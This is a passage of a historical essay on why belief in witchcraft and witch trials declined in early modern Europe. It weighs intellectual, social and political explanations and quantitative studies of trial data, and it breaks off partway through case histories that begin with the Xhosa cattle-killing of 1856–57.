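Most of this evidence comes from published books, and authors had reasons to publish one thing and think another. In 1669 John Wagstaffe, an Oxford-educated sceptic, complained that believers in witchcraft thought it no slander to call anyone who disagreed an atheist. As long as that charge could ruin a career, published books understated how many people had doubts. By the middle of the next century, believers risked ridicule instead. When the head of a Cambridge college bought a charm, people called him a fool. Educated men who still feared witches now had a reason to keep quiet, so published opinion probably changed later and more sharply than private opinion.

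A few private papers show something of the difference. In the 1660s a drumming spirit supposedly disturbed the house of John Mompesson in Wiltshire, and the case became famous as the Drummer of Tedworth. Charles II sent two noblemen to investigate. One of them, the Earl of Chesterfield, recorded his deep scepticism in his diary (Hunter 2020, *Michael Hunter's "The Decline of Magic"*). Glanvill used the same case as one of his main pieces of evidence that spirits were real.

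Lecky saw a related difficulty in the difference between what he called professed and realised belief. People may go on professing a doctrine that no longer affects anything they do. Such opinions, he wrote, "perish by indifference, not by controversy". A clergyman of 1730 who said that witches had existed in biblical times, but never suspected a living neighbour, still professed the doctrine even though he no longer feared witches.

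Books are also a biased guide to why people stopped believing. A treatise against witchcraft beliefs is meant to present arguments, so its author is unlikely to mention that he stopped believing because his friends were laughing at him. Anyone who relies on printed works will therefore tend to find intellectual causes and miss social ones, which matters when comparing the historians' competing explanations.

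### Mechanical nature

Trevor-Roper accepted Lecky's puzzle and thought he could solve it. Arguments against witchcraft had failed, he said, because belief in witches was only a peripheral part of a larger picture of the universe, in which spirits acted everywhere, and sceptics had left the rest of that picture unchallenged. In the seventeenth century Descartes and others challenged its central assumptions by describing nature as a machine whose parts move only when other parts push them. Once educated people accepted this, he argued, the Devil no longer had a place in their view of the world, and Weyer's old complaints suddenly seemed sensible.

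This explains how a belief could fall without anyone refuting it directly, and at least one writer, Bekker, did draw the conclusion. But Descartes wrote next to nothing about witches, and Boyle and Glanvill admired the new science yet defended the belief in witchcraft. Their position was not obviously inconsistent, because demonologists had long taught that the Devil worked through natural causes that humans did not understand. Discovering that nature obeyed laws did not show that he never used them. Bekker could answer this only by also claiming that a spirit without a body cannot move anything, which many of his readers rejected.

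Thomas offered a looser version in *Religion and the Decline of Magic* (1971), which covers England and is still the most influential book on the subject. He emphasised that in the seventeenth century people came to assume that the universe was orderly, and became confident that someone would eventually find natural causes for whatever still seemed mysterious. This optimism came before the cures. A gentleman of 1700 whose child died of an unexplained fever had little better medicine than his grandfather, but he could now suppose that the fever had a cause that physicians would one day find. Thomas also noted that English witchcraft accusations often began when someone refused charity to an old woman, was cursed by her, and then suffered a misfortune. Regular poor relief may have made such quarrels rarer.

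Thomas's account fits the dates better than any theory that credits actual medical progress. It can also explain why sceptics without mechanical philosophy could already reject demons. Scot, for example, thought that nature was full of hidden sympathies and antipathies, which gave him natural causes for strange events. But the theory describes the change more than it explains it. If people stopped believing in witches because they had become confident in natural causes, the source of that confidence still needs explaining.

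The evidence is also thin. Machielsen and Pfeffer (2023), in *A Work out of Time*, agree with Hunter that Thomas devoted remarkably few of his hundreds of pages to the decline itself. He relied heavily on clergymen and other educated writers for what ordinary people thought, and he admitted that he had no scientific way to measure changes in past thinking. Pfeffer (2021) recalls in *The Contribution of the Early Modern Humanities to "Disenchantment"* that Thomas was also baffled that educated opinion had reversed while the standard arguments hardly changed.

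### Parties, coffee houses and pagans

Bostridge (1997), in *Witchcraft and its transformations, c.1650-c.1750*, argues that witchcraft remained a serious subject in English public life well into the eighteenth century, and that politics did as much as reason to make it ridiculous. Belief in witches can unite a community against an outsider, but one faction can also use it against another. Hutchinson belonged to the Whigs, one of England's two parties, and devoted a large part of his book to the conviction of Jane Wenham in 1712. If witchcraft had come to look like the other party's cause, the Whigs' success could have made it disreputable without anyone disproving it. Peter Elmer applies similar reasoning to the trials. Reviews in History's *Witchcraft, Witch-hunting and Politics in Early Modern England* summarises his case studies, which link prosecutions, and their eventual end, to local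 political and religious quarrels.

Hunter dismisses the role of party politics as "mere froth". He cites a sceptical manuscript by a Jacobite, a supporter of the exiled Stuart kings, who should have been a believer if opinions had divided by party. One manuscript can't refute a general tendency. A bigger problem for the party explanation is that educated people also stopped believing in the Netherlands and France, which had no Whig party.

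Hunter himself thinks scepticism spread through talk among the wits of London's coffee houses, who mocked witches along with much else in religion, and that books such as Wagstaffe's preserve only a little of that talk. Nearly all of Wagstaffe's arguments were already in Scot, but by Wagstaffe's time there was an audience for his cynical, punchy manner. Deists, who believed in a God but not in miracles or revelation, took up the theme and made witchcraft their most laughable example of superstition. Respectable people held back at first because they did not want to be associated with freethinkers. Later, clergymen and physicians realised that they could give up belief in witches without damaging Christianity, and they adopted the freethinkers' conclusion while denying where it came from.

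This fits Lecky's observation that scepticism started with freethinkers, spread to the educated laity and reached the clergy last. It also explains why Bekker's boldness hurt him and Hutchinson's caution helped him. But few conversations were recorded, and much of Hunter's evidence comes from people who were shocked by what they heard. Ralph Thoresby, a pious antiquary from Leeds, twice left London coffee houses horrified by the talk there. The review in Reviews in History points out that if such opinions had been common, Thoresby should not have been so surprised. Hunter also does not explain why the wits were sceptical.

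Hunter concludes that Enlightenment thinkers rejected magic "not for good reasons but for bad ones", because they laughed at it instead of testing it. He finds the later scientists arrogant about their laws of nature, unlike Boyle, who at least went on collecting cases. This conclusion is awkward for anyone hoping to learn from this history how to correct false beliefs, because mockery can drive out true beliefs just as well. Some writers of the time called ridicule a "test of truth", on the theory that it would rebound on anyone who aimed it at something worthy. The history of Scot's book is evidence against this theory. His jokes were as good in 1584 as in 1665, and witches were as unreal, but people didn't laugh until some eighty years later.

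Pfeffer thinks historians have overlooked a line of argument from this period, in which scholars began to study belief in witches as a historical fact that needed explaining. Protestants had long attacked Catholic ceremonies as leftovers of pagan religion, and by the seventeenth century scholars had a great deal of learned research to draw on. Bekker's whole first volume is a comparative history of pagan, Jewish and early Christian ideas about spirits, meant to show that supposedly Christian ones were pagan inventions. Wagstaffe opened by saying that it was more apt to call people who affirmed witchcraft heathens than to call people who denied it atheists. Hunter, as Levitin summarises him, also credits scholars before freethinkers, and argues that they recast popular belief as a history of imposture and credulity.

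The historical argument, that belief in witches had pagan origins, was easier for Christian readers to accept because rejecting the belief could make them feel more orthodox. But a pagan origin doesn't make a belief false, and Wagstaffe took his classical references from the Jesuit demonologist Martin Delrio, who had collected them to prove that witches existed in every age. Pfeffer presents the change in historical thinking as one more part of the explanation, which seems about right.

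### Laughing at old women

Lecky asked why educated men no longer believed the story of an old woman on a broomstick. Machielsen finds an answer in Lecky's own words, arguing that they stopped believing it partly because they were educated men and she was an old woman.

No respectable Christian could attend a sabbath and report on it, so demonologists had to rely on people who said they had been there. In 1523 the Italian nobleman Gianfrancesco Pico della Mirandola published a dialogue in which three learned men question an illiterate witch as their expert, and her testimony helps to convert the sceptic among them. A century and a half later, gentlemen found it embarrassing that a learned theory depended on such witnesses. Most of the accused were women, many of them old and poor, and sceptics used that against the theory. Scot described them as lame, bleary-eyed, foul and wrinkled. Hutchinson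 put a biblical warning against "old wives' fables" on his title page. As Spee had explained, the women's confessions often repeated what interrogators had told them to say, but the ridicule depended on the stories coming from such women.

Disbelief then became a mark of good breeding. Machielsen suggests that people professed scepticism partly because others of their class did. They may also have feared that their social inferiors would trick or mock them. On this view, a gentleman could disbelieve without weighing any arguments, and some of the scepticism may have been more rhetorical than real.

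Machielsen first made this case in his 2020 review of Hunter's book. He listed the passages in which Hunter's own sources sneer at popular tales, gossip and doting old women, and complained that Hunter did not notice the pattern until page 160. Hunter had written that associating such ideas with the "vulgar" was not a cause of educated disbelief but "a corollary of it". In his view, gentlemen decided that witches were nonsense and then looked down on the villagers who disagreed. Hunter replied in print that Machielsen's argument was "slightly lazy". In 2021, Machielsen accused historians of ignoring how much misogyny had helped the sceptics.

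The disagreement is about whether contempt or disbelief came first, which is hard to settle from the documents. If contempt came first, it should appear in the writings of men who still believed in witches, and if disbelief did, there should be early sceptics who didn't sneer. But the two usually turn up in the same books. Machielsen admits that his theory leaves the timing open, since a witch's sex and illiteracy did not bother Pico, and Scot's mockery of old women failed in 1584. Hunter's coffee-house wits could have started the bandwagon, and the concern for status that Machielsen describes could explain why so many others joined it, so the two accounts are more compatible than the exchange suggests.

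Levack, whom Machielsen cites, finds it ironic that peasants who kept their superstitions perhaps made it easier for the elite to abandon theirs.

### Belief without the educated

In 1749 the clergyman Conyers Middleton declared belief in witches "utterly extinct", according to *Michael Hunter*, theartsdesk's review of Hunter's book. Two years later a crowd near Tring, in Hertfordshire, seized an elderly woman, Ruth Osborne, and her husband as witches and dragged them through a pond. She died, and the courts, which had once sentenced people to death for witchcraft, hanged one of the ringleaders, Thomas Colley, for her murder.

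In 1768 John Wesley reproached the learned for dismissing witchcraft as "old wives' fables", the biblical phrase on Hutchinson's title page. He travelled constantly among ordinary people, many of whom agreed with him about witches. Ridicule from the learned had not changed their minds, and was not meant to. Gentlemen learned from jokes about credulous villagers how they were expected to behave, but the jokes gave a villager with a sick cow no reason to stop suspecting the neighbour.

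Lecky knew of similar cases in France. In 1807 people in Mayenne tortured a beggar and burned him alive for sorcery. In 1850 a court at Tarbes tried a couple named Soubervie who had killed a woman by holding her over burning straw and pressing a red-hot iron to her mouth. The couple believed she had made the wife ill by witchcraft, and said a priest had told them so. Witnesses testified to their excellent character, and the jury recommended mercy. The court sentenced them to four months in prison and ordered them to pay the dead woman's husband twenty-five francs a year.

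Historians disagree about when the fear of witches ended in Britain. Young notes that Owen Davies found it still alive in the later nineteenth century and fading fast after that, a somewhat earlier date than Waters gives. Whichever date is right, Descartes, party politics and coffee-house wit can explain the loss of belief in only a small part of the population, because they had taken effect by about 1750 and ordinary people went on fearing witches for at least another century.

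## Trial data on printing, religious rivalry and state power

Portuguese villagers feared witches, but Portugal executed only seven people for witchcraft, by a count that Leeson and Russ quote. The prince-abbots of Ellwangen, who ruled a small territory in south-west Germany, executed about 360, according to figures that Johnson and Koyama cite. Neither the records of a single court nor growing doubt among the educated, which came later, can explain that gap. Since the early 2000s, economists and sociologists have therefore listed trials from many places and checked which local conditions went with them, mainly printed demonology, rivalry between churches, the weather and the strength of governments.

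These studies mostly use regression, a method for estimating how much the number of witch trials changed with one condition while the others stayed the same. The results depend on which trials left a record. Leeson and Russ compiled the largest list, from 37 sources. It covers 43,240 people tried for witchcraft in 21 countries between 1300 and 1850, less than half the usual estimate of the total. It includes 6,887 deaths in Germany, where courts probably executed nearly 25,000 people.

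### The *Malleus* and the example of neighbours

The Dominican friar Heinrich Kramer published the *Malleus Maleficarum*, or "Hammer of Witches", at Speyer in 1487. Jacob Sprenger, a Cologne theologian whom older accounts name as co-author, probably wrote none of it. Kramer was an experienced inquisitor. In 1484 a chaplain had called him to Ravensburg, where people blamed a group of women for strange weather and an outbreak of plague, and his investigation ended in two executions. Other churchmen had obstructed his witch hunts, and he promoted the book as a reproach to them.

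Earlier writers such as Johannes Nider had described witches and the moral failings that produced them. Kramer added instructions for investigating, interrogating and convicting them. He told secular judges that prosecuting witches was their job and that they could relax the ordinary rules of proof in these cases. The first edition of his book carried a papal bull and an endorsement from the Cologne theologians, which made its contents look like settled doctrine.

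Printers in nine cities issued 28 editions of the *Malleus*, in one burst that ended by 1520 and another between 1574 and 1620. Most books of the time, including other manuals for witch-hunters, had only one edition. More than eight hundred copies of the *Malleus* survive, three times the number for the next most popular manual.

Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao, in *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe*, tested whether cities began to try witches after these printings. They followed 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire, the loose federation that covered most of Germany, from 1400 to 1679, though their main model stops at 1650. For each year, the model estimates the odds that a city with no previous witch trial would hold its first. Only about a quarter of the cities ever held one, so the chance in any year was around one in a thousand. A city leaves the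 data after its first trial, so the study is about how witch hunting started and can't explain why it stopped.

The model estimates that the odds of a first trial were about 30 per cent higher in a year when printers had issued about 2.8 editions in the previous decade than in an average year, when they had issued 1.1. The coefficient in the results table is 0.26 on a logarithmic scale, with an 89 per cent interval from 0.03 to 0.55, so the increase could plausibly be as small as 3 per cent or as large as 73 per cent.

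Doten-Snitker and colleagues had expected the *Malleus* to have a stronger effect near the cities that printed it, but distance made no detectable difference, perhaps because books travel. The case for printing therefore rests entirely on timing. In any given year the number of recent editions is the same for all 553 cities, so anything else that set the 1490s or the 1590s apart from the 1540s could be mistaken for an effect of the book.

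Printers may also have been responding to demand, since witch-hunting picked up again after 1560 and they did not resume printing the *Malleus* until 1574. Doten-Snitker and colleagues considered this possibility and pointed out that only five of the nine printing cities held any trials, and three of those five held none after 1489. This shows that printers weren't responding to demand in their own cities. It doesn't rule out demand elsewhere, because a printer could sell a Latin handbook to judges anywhere in Europe.

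The example of other cities had a much larger effect. When the number of people tried nearby in the previous ten years was one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) above average, the odds of a first trial were about 3.4 times as high (interval 2.5 to 4.7). Cities with more direct trade links were also more likely to begin holding trials. Doten-Snitker and colleagues conclude that magistrates learned the new theory from books but often waited to act on it until their neighbours had.

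Some of this apparent imitation may have another explanation. In 1599 interrogators at Bazuel, in northern France, tortured a widow named Reine Perceval until she named people she said she had danced with at the sabbath. Several of them lived in the next village, as Johnson and Koyama recount. A hunt could cross a boundary this way even if no magistrate had read Kramer or imitated his neighbours. Nearby cities may also have shared a ruler, a bishop or a well-kept archive.

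### Rival churches

Leeson and Russ think churches used witch trials as a kind of advertising. For most of the Middle Ages the Catholic Church had few competitors in western Europe and could have them condemned as heretics. It could still do this to Protestants in Spain, Italy and Portugal, where rulers and people stayed loyal. In Germany, too many princes had become Lutherans for this to work, and in 1555 the Peace of Augsburg made their religion legal. Clergy there had to attract people instead of forcing them, and one way was to show that their church offered the best protection against the Devil. Executions suited this purpose because they drew crowds of hundreds or thousands and usually included a sermon. In 1648 the Peace of Westphalia fixed the religion of each territory in the Holy Roman Empire. The churches then had much less to gain from competing, and trials became far less common.

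Courts mostly tried members of their own church, which would make sense if the trials were meant to impress wavering followers rather than to get rid of religious rivals. A Catholic bishop could do this by burning anyone his subjects feared, including other Catholics.

No good figures exist for how many Catholics and Protestants lived in each territory, so Leeson and Russ measured religious rivalry by counting battles. They compared 424 battles in the wars of religion between 1522 and 1654 with the number of people tried for witchcraft in each country and decade from 1500 to 1699. Each additional battle went with about 8 per cent more people tried. Some countries may have been prone to both, so they also compared each country only with itself, after removing changes that affected all of Europe. The figure fell to about 3 per cent. Battles one or two decades in the future had no detectable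 connection with current trials. This is what we would expect if battles led to trials, because a trial in 1600 can't have been a response to a battle in 1615.

Battles are an imperfect measure of religious competition because war also brought hunger and disease and disrupted courts, all of which could have led to witch trials without any competition for worshippers. The data include the battles of the English Civil War as conflicts between rival Protestant churches, but the East Anglian hunt of the 1640s owed much to the collapse of central control.

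Battles and trials are also only loosely related. Switzerland had four of the battles and 9,796 of the people tried, while England had 65 battles and 1,197 people tried. Norway and Finland had no battles, yet both tried more people per head than Germany. Across all the countries and decades, battles alone account for about 6 per cent of the variation in trials.

The study of 553 cities gives the theory mixed support. Cities were more likely to hold their first trial in decades when there had been many religious battles somewhere in the region, but less likely if the battles were nearby. If trials were advertisements, they should have been most common in contested areas. Religious upheaval may have encouraged both wars and witch trials without one depending on the other.

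Leeson and Russ also mention a petition that the Protestants of Wertheim sent to their count at Christmas 1628, asking for more prosecutions because Catholic Bamberg and Würzburg had already begun to root out their witches. This could be churches competing or one town copying another, and we can't tell which from counts of trials and battles.

### Bad harvests and rich landowners

Oster (2004), in *Witchcraft, Weather and Economic Growth in Renaissance Europe*, argues that cold weather led to witch-hunting because people looked for someone to punish when harvests failed. Temperatures in Europe were about two degrees Fahrenheit lower during the Little Ice Age than in the centuries before it, and the 1590s, when witch-hunting was intense, were among its coldest years. People already believed that witches could ruin crops, and Kramer devoted a chapter to how they raised hailstorms.

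Oster compared trials with temperatures in 11 regions, decade by decade, from 1520 to 1770. A decade that was one standard deviation colder than usual had about 0.2 standard deviations more trials. In Geneva, which had yearly figures, trials were also more common after three cold years, but the statistical evidence was weaker.

Few of the 11 regions had their own weather records, so Oster used records from neighbouring areas. One Swiss temperature series stands in for Geneva, Neuchâtel, Basel, Franche-Comté and the whole area under the Parlement of Paris, and a Russian series stands in for Estonia and Finland. None of the regions is German.

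When Leeson and Russ repeated the test with their longer list of trials, first for the same countries and then with Germany added, the effect of cold was too small to distinguish from zero. Doten-Snitker and colleagues compared each year's growing season with the previous sixty in the same place, which is closer to what a farmer would have noticed, and found no effect of temperature or rainfall. But they studied only cities, and crop failures may have mattered more to accusers in villages. These results weaken the weather explanation but are not strong enough to rule it out.

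In Scotland the relationship was the opposite. *Elites, Weather Shocks, and Witchcraft Trials in Scotland* (Christian 2017) used a database of 3,098 suspects from a period when witchcraft was a crime there, and found more trials after warm years, which were good for Scottish farming. Trials also increased when prices rose for herring and wool, exports that brought money to landowners and merchants. The price of oats, which ordinary people ate, made no difference.

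Christian's explanation is that someone had to pay for a trial. Imprisoning one suspected witch in Aberdeen in 1596 cost 20 Scottish pounds (4,800 pence), or 120 days' wages for a labourer earning 40 pence a day. Most suspects owned too little to pay, so the bill went to a landowner's estate or the town council. Greed is therefore an unlikely motive for the trials.

Christian's data are indirect too. The temperatures are reconstructed from sources such as tree rings and ice cores, and the prices come from English and foreign markets. But the study draws attention to a step that Oster's account leaves out, since a trial needed both an accuser and a court with the money to hear the case. Bad years may have produced more accusers and good years more money, in which case the effect of the economy would depend on which was scarcer. These studies can't settle the point because they count only trials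 and miss complaints that nobody could afford to pursue.

### French taxes and French trials

Johnson and Koyama make the most careful case that weak government was to blame for witch trials. They argue that collecting taxes required courts that applied the same rules everywhere. When the French Crown needed money for war, it therefore had to make its courts follow common rules, which had the unintended effect of reducing witch trials.

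Of 21 tax regions in France, 12 tried at least one witch between 1550 and 1609, seven did so between 1610 and 1649, and three did so between 1650 and 1699. Over the same period, the Crown became much better at raising money. Receipts per head from the *taille*, its main direct tax, quadrupled between 1635 and 1660.

Two national trends can coincide by accident, so Johnson and Koyama also looked within regions, using a model designed for counts. When a region's tax per head rose about 2.7-fold (one unit on their logarithmic scale, or about one standard deviation), its expected number of trials fell to 44% of its previous level. From the average of 36 trials across all regions and periods, that is a reduction of about 20. They write that the increase "leads to about 16 fewer trials", but 16 is the number of trials that remain (36 × 0.44).

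The estimate comes from only 42 observations. Seven of the 21 regions had no recorded trials in any period, and the method cannot use them because their trial counts never changed. About nine-tenths of the trials come from three regions, Metz-Alsace, Gascony and Montpellier. Leaving out Metz-Alsace does not weaken the result. But Brittany and Provence paid about as little *taille* per head as Montpellier, and Brittany had one recorded trial and Provence two, compared with 679 in Montpellier, so low taxes alone were not enough to start a hunt.

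Some of the regions listed without trials probably had them. The main list has none for the region around Châlons, but the historian Alfred Soman found 167 in Champagne, and Johnson and Koyama assigned these to the Châlons region in a second, fuller data set. With the extra trials the ratio became 0.49. Regional tax receipts survive only from 1600, so for the first period Johnson and Koyama used those of 1600 to 1609. When they estimated the earlier receipts from other sources, the ratio ranged from 0.29 to 0.67, depending on whether they allowed for nationwide changes over time, and the weaker of these results was not statistically significant. Higher taxes seem to have gone with fewer trials, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

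### Why a distant court would be stricter

Johnson and Koyama also built a small mathematical model of their argument about panic spreading from town to town. In the model, senior judges are stricter than local ones even though they fear witches just as much.

Two neighbouring regions each have a court. Each court decides how far to depart from proper procedure in order to convict witches. Call the departure *s*, so that a court with *s* = 0 follows the rules exactly. The local people want a departure of *d*. The court tries to make this total as small as possible:

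(*s* − *d*)²/2 + *g*·*s*²/2

The first part is the harm from disappointing the public, who may riot or kill the suspect themselves. The second is the money spent on the trials and the disorder they cause, weighted by *g*.

Public demand depends partly on a basic level of fear, *q*, which covers things like bad weather and alarming sermons. It also depends on the court next door, because convictions there spread the fear. If the neighbour's departure is *s′*, then

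*d* = *q* + *b*·*s′*

where *b* is between 0 and 1 and measures how easily fear spreads.

A local court treats its neighbour's behaviour as given. Its total is smallest when a tiny change in *s* makes no difference to it, which happens when (*s* − *d*) + *g*·*s* = 0. This gives *s* = (*q* + *b*·*s′*)/(1 + *g*). The two courts are alike, so both end up with the same departure, and putting *s′* = *s* gives

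*s* = *q*/(1 + *g* − *b*)

A central court is responsible for both regions and adds up their costs. It knows that relaxing the rules in one region will increase demand in the other. If it sets the same *s* everywhere, demand is *q* + *b*·*s*, and the cost in each region is ((1 − *b*)·*s* − *q*)²/2 + *g*·*s*²/2. The minimum is at

*s* = *q*(1 − *b*)/((1 − *b*)² + *g*)

With *q* = 1 and *g* = *b* = 0.5, local courts settle at 1 and the central court at about 0.67. The published paper's formula gives 0.5 for the central court because of an algebra error that replaced *b*² with *b*. Correcting it narrows the gap between the courts but does not change the conclusion.

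The central court in this model is stricter than the local ones only because it takes account of how fear spreads, not because it is more sceptical. If fear did not spread (*b* = 0), or if trials cost nothing (*g* = 0), the two kinds of court would behave identically. At least one official reasoned in much this way. The Comte d'Argenson, who ran the Paris police under Louis XIV, reported that formal trials of supposed sorcerers did harm by causing scandal. He recommended shutting the ringleaders in an asylum, where everyone could forget about them.

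The model assumes that the central court can make local courts obey. It also leaves out the possibility that the people at the top want more trials than those below them, as happened in some places.

### Did state power matter?

Leeson and Russ tested the weak-government theory on other countries. They too measured a state's strength by its tax revenue per head. Lower revenue went with more people tried, and the effect was nearly as large as that of battles. The effect of revenue disappeared when they counted people tried per million inhabitants instead. They concluded that religious rivalry mattered more than weak government.

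In the French test, Johnson and Koyama asked what happened in a region as its own taxes rose. In this test, Leeson and Russ allowed for changes over time but not for lasting differences between countries, so they were largely asking whether high-tax countries had fewer trials than low-tax ones. They had tax figures for only six countries: Austria, England, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. These countries account for under a fifth of the people on their own list and exclude Germany, Switzerland and Scotland. Putting all the rival theories into one model left them with 33 observations from England and France, and they sensibly drew no conclusions from it about which effect was larger.

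Johnson and Koyama found no tax figures for most of the states in the Empire or for the Swiss cantons, which are the places that matter most, and better statistics may never fill the gap. They count the gap as evidence for their argument, since governments too fragmented to keep uniform accounts were presumably too fragmented to control their courts. Their reasoning is plausible, but it doesn't make up for the missing data.

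Among German cities, free and imperial cities, which governed themselves or answered only to the emperor, had nearly five times the odds of holding a first trial, according to the results table of Doten-Snitker and colleagues, though the percentages in their text do not match it. This is some evidence for the weak-government theory, which predicts more trials where nobody nearby could overrule a city's judges. But members of the Hanseatic League, a federation of trading cities that also largely ran their own affairs, had only about an eighth of the odds of other cities. They were mostly in the north and east, far from the presses that printed the *Malleus* and from the main religious frontier, so their low odds may have had little to do with how they were governed.

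Scotland is the hardest case, and both sides cite it as evidence. Christian describes a centralised system in which local elites needed permission from the Privy Council or parliament in Edinburgh before they could try a witch, and treats the hunts as a product of effective government. Johnson and Koyama see a weak state, because local men tortured suspects without the warrant the law required and the Council could not stop them. The two accounts are compatible, because Edinburgh controlled who could hold a trial but had little control over how local men obtained confessions.

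Much of the dispute comes from treating state power as a single quantity. Tax revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a government's orders reached the provinces, but not to what those orders were. The Parlement of Paris approved only 4.7 per cent of the death sentences for witchcraft that came before it between 1611 and 1640. In Edinburgh the authorities usually let the trials go ahead, and in Ellwangen the ruler himself was behind the hunt. The French evidence supports a narrower claim than Johnson and Koyama set out to prove, namely that trials became rarer where a higher court both wanted fewer of them and could enforce its wishes.

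### What the counts leave out

None of these studies measures belief. Doten-Snitker and colleagues treat a city's first trial as a sign that its leaders had adopted the new theory of witchcraft. But a council that held a trial to calm an angry crowd, or simply copied a neighboring city, would look the same in their data. About three-quarters of the cities had no recorded trial, and there is no reason to think their inhabitants did not fear witches.

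Leeson and Russ have to appeal to popular belief to explain why the trials ended. Their theory predicts the sharp drop that followed 1648, but trials continued at a lower level for another fifty years. They suggest that people had come to expect protection from witches, and that demand for trials disappeared only after the scientific revolution wore down popular belief. They have no data on this, and English history is evidence against it, since a crowd killed Ruth Osborne as a suspected witch in 1751, more than thirty years after the last English trial.

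Johnson and Koyama argue, more cautiously, that taxes and courts did more than changes of mind to end the French trials. But in their main model, even after allowing for taxes, trials fell to 36 per cent of their first-period level in the second period and 23 per cent in the third. Something that affected the whole country caused those drops. It may have been fading belief, as they acknowledge, or any other change throughout France at the time.

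Better evidence about belief comes from an episode that no regression could have captured. In 1670 an apprentice weaver called Bacqué toured up to thirty villages in south-west France with two members of the regional high court at Pau. The inhabitants of each village filed past him in the square, and he identified 6,210 people in all as witches. The court had begun proceedings when Henri Pussort, an uncle of the finance minister Jean-Baptiste Colbert, tried to stop them, and several nobles at Versailles had an inquiry opened against Pussort. Colbert had the weaver taken to the Bastille and annulled the prosecutions. In his edict he objected that such an irregular procedure would ensnare most of the province and disturb the peace of families. He gave disorder and injustice as his reasons for stopping the prosecutions, and did not argue that witchcraft was impossible.

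In their own model, with the numbers used above, replacing the local courts with a central one reduces the departure from proper procedure by a third, from 1 to 0.67. The public's demand for such departures falls by only a ninth, from 1.5 to about 1.33. The villagers get fewer convictions but remain nearly as frightened as before.

In 1766 the Habsburg ruler Maria Theresa issued a law on sorcery that banned pricking suspects, dunking them in cold water and searching them for the Devil's mark. It also limited torture so severely that convictions became almost impossible. The law did not deny that witches existed, but the trial count for the Habsburg lands drops to zero, just as it would have if everyone there had stopped believing in them.

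## Three case histories: a dated prophecy, photographed spirits and the satanic abuse scare

The fear of witches faded too gradually for anyone to date its end. Other false beliefs rose and fell faster, and the people involved recorded what they expected and what happened instead. In 1856 a Xhosa girl in southern Africa prophesied that the dead would soon rise. From the 1860s photographers sold pictures that supposedly showed the spirits of customers' dead relatives. In the 1980s police and therapists in the United States and Britain began looking for satanic cults that abused children. Only the Xhosa prophecy included dates, so comparing the three cases gives a rough test of whether a false belief ends sooner when it can be publicly disproved on a known day.

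### The Xhosa cattle-killing

In 1853 a ship carrying Friesian bulls brought lungsickness, an incurable cattle disease, to southern Africa. The disease soon reached the Xhosa, a cattle-keeping people in what is now the Eastern Cape, and killed as many as 100,000 of their cattle. The Xhosa had just lost a three-year war against the British, whose troops had burned their crops and seized their herds. *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1987) explains that the Xhosa blamed serious disease on witchcraft or on wrongdoing that had angered the spirits. King Sarhili executed more than twenty people for witchcraft or for breaking the cattle quarantine, but the disease kept spreading.

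In April 1856 Nongqawuse, a girl of about sixteen, said that two men who had died long ago had spoken to her while she was guarding the fields from birds. They told her that witchcraft had polluted all the living cattle. The Xhosa were to kill them, throw away their corn, stop planting, and build new houses and grain pits. Then the dead would rise, bringing healthy herds.

This seemed less strange to the Xhosa than it does to modern readers. They believed the dead stayed close to their families, and missionaries had been preaching the resurrection for forty years. About six months before Nongqawuse showed Sarhili the "new people" in the sea, a missionary had shown him a picture of Christ walking on the water.

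Peires estimates that 85 per cent of Xhosa men obeyed, that they killed 400,000 cattle, and that 40,000 people starved to death. He explains the 85 per cent figure in an earlier article, *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (1986). In seven chiefdoms under British rule, only 16.6 per cent of the men counted in January 1857 were still there in December. Peires treats the rest as believers who had starved or gone to look for food. But these were the worst-affected chiefdoms, so 85 per cent may be too high for the Xhosa as a whole.

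Some people also obeyed without believing. The Xhosa historian William Gqoba, who published an account in 1888, wrote that relatives with stabbing spears forced some people to kill their cattle. Gxabagxaba, one of Sarhili's councillors, said he did not believe the prophets but gave up his herd out of loyalty to the king.

### How the prophecy survived its dates

Nongqawuse said the dead would rise in mid-August 1856. When they did not, Sarhili announced that people had spoiled the prophecy by selling cattle instead of sacrificing them. Some believers decided it had been a mistake to exclude the whites, and urged the whites to kill their cattle too. The prophecy failed again in November, January and February. Nongqawuse and her uncle Mhlakaza, who helped spread her message, now blamed the unbelievers, saying the new cattle could not rise until all the old ones were dead.

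This excuse was hard to refute because, as long as one man kept a cow, believers could blame him for the failure and had a reason to attack his herd. It was an auxiliary assumption, a secondary assumption that people can blame for a failed prediction while keeping their main belief.

The first failure did not slow the killing. Very few of the Ngqika, one branch of the Xhosa, had killed cattle before August, but many did after a new round of prophecies in September. Chief Feni held out for almost a year. He started killing his cattle in April 1857, two months after the worst disappointment, because lungsickness had reached them.

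*Ingxoxo enkulu ngoNongqawuse (A Great Debate about Nongqawuse's Era)* (Bradford and Qotole, 2008) includes Gqoba's description of that disappointment. Believers expected the sun to rise red and set again at once, leaving a darkness in which wild animals would eat anyone outdoors. They tied their doors shut and peeped through the gaps all day, but the sun rose as usual. The next day the young people left one settlement to find out what had happened. Some old women waited there for a few days and then set out for a mission station. One collapsed on the way, and another walked past without helping her.

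The movement ended in May 1857, when the prophecy failed on its last date. By then some 80 per cent of the Xhosa had starved or were wandering in search of food. The Cape's governor, Sir George Grey, gave most of their remaining land to white settlers and the colony's black allies. But in 1859 an official reported that Nongqawuse's supporters, now scattered across Cape farms, were still talking about miracles.

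### Who refused

Most Xhosa never visited Nongqawuse and had only contradictory reports, so Peires thinks they decided according to attitudes they already held. A few people did visit her. Mjuza expected his father, a famous prophet, to return from the dead, and was ready to believe Nongqawuse until he met her and concluded that she was a fake.

Peires tested the obvious explanations for who believed and found exceptions to nearly all of them. Chief Anta, whose herds escaped lungsickness, refused to kill his cattle, but the Mfengu, allies of the colony, also refused after reportedly losing 90 per cent or more of theirs. Chief Phatho had helped the British in the last war but became a believer, while Soga had fought them and did not. The two Christian chiefs refused, but so did Toyise, who had executed a man for witchcraft. Most women supported the prophecy, though some laughed at it.

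Peires finds a better explanation in the names the Xhosa gave the two sides. Believers were *amathamba*, "soft" ones, who put the community before themselves, and unbelievers were *amagogotya*, "hard" ones. He argues that the unbelievers' leaders were wealthy men who had begun to sell food that custom expected them to share. In one chiefdom, at least 6 of the 28 second-rank councillors (21 per cent) were unbelievers, compared with 5 to 10 per cent of all men there. But Peires could firmly identify the side of only nine of the 28, so this comparison depends on very few people.

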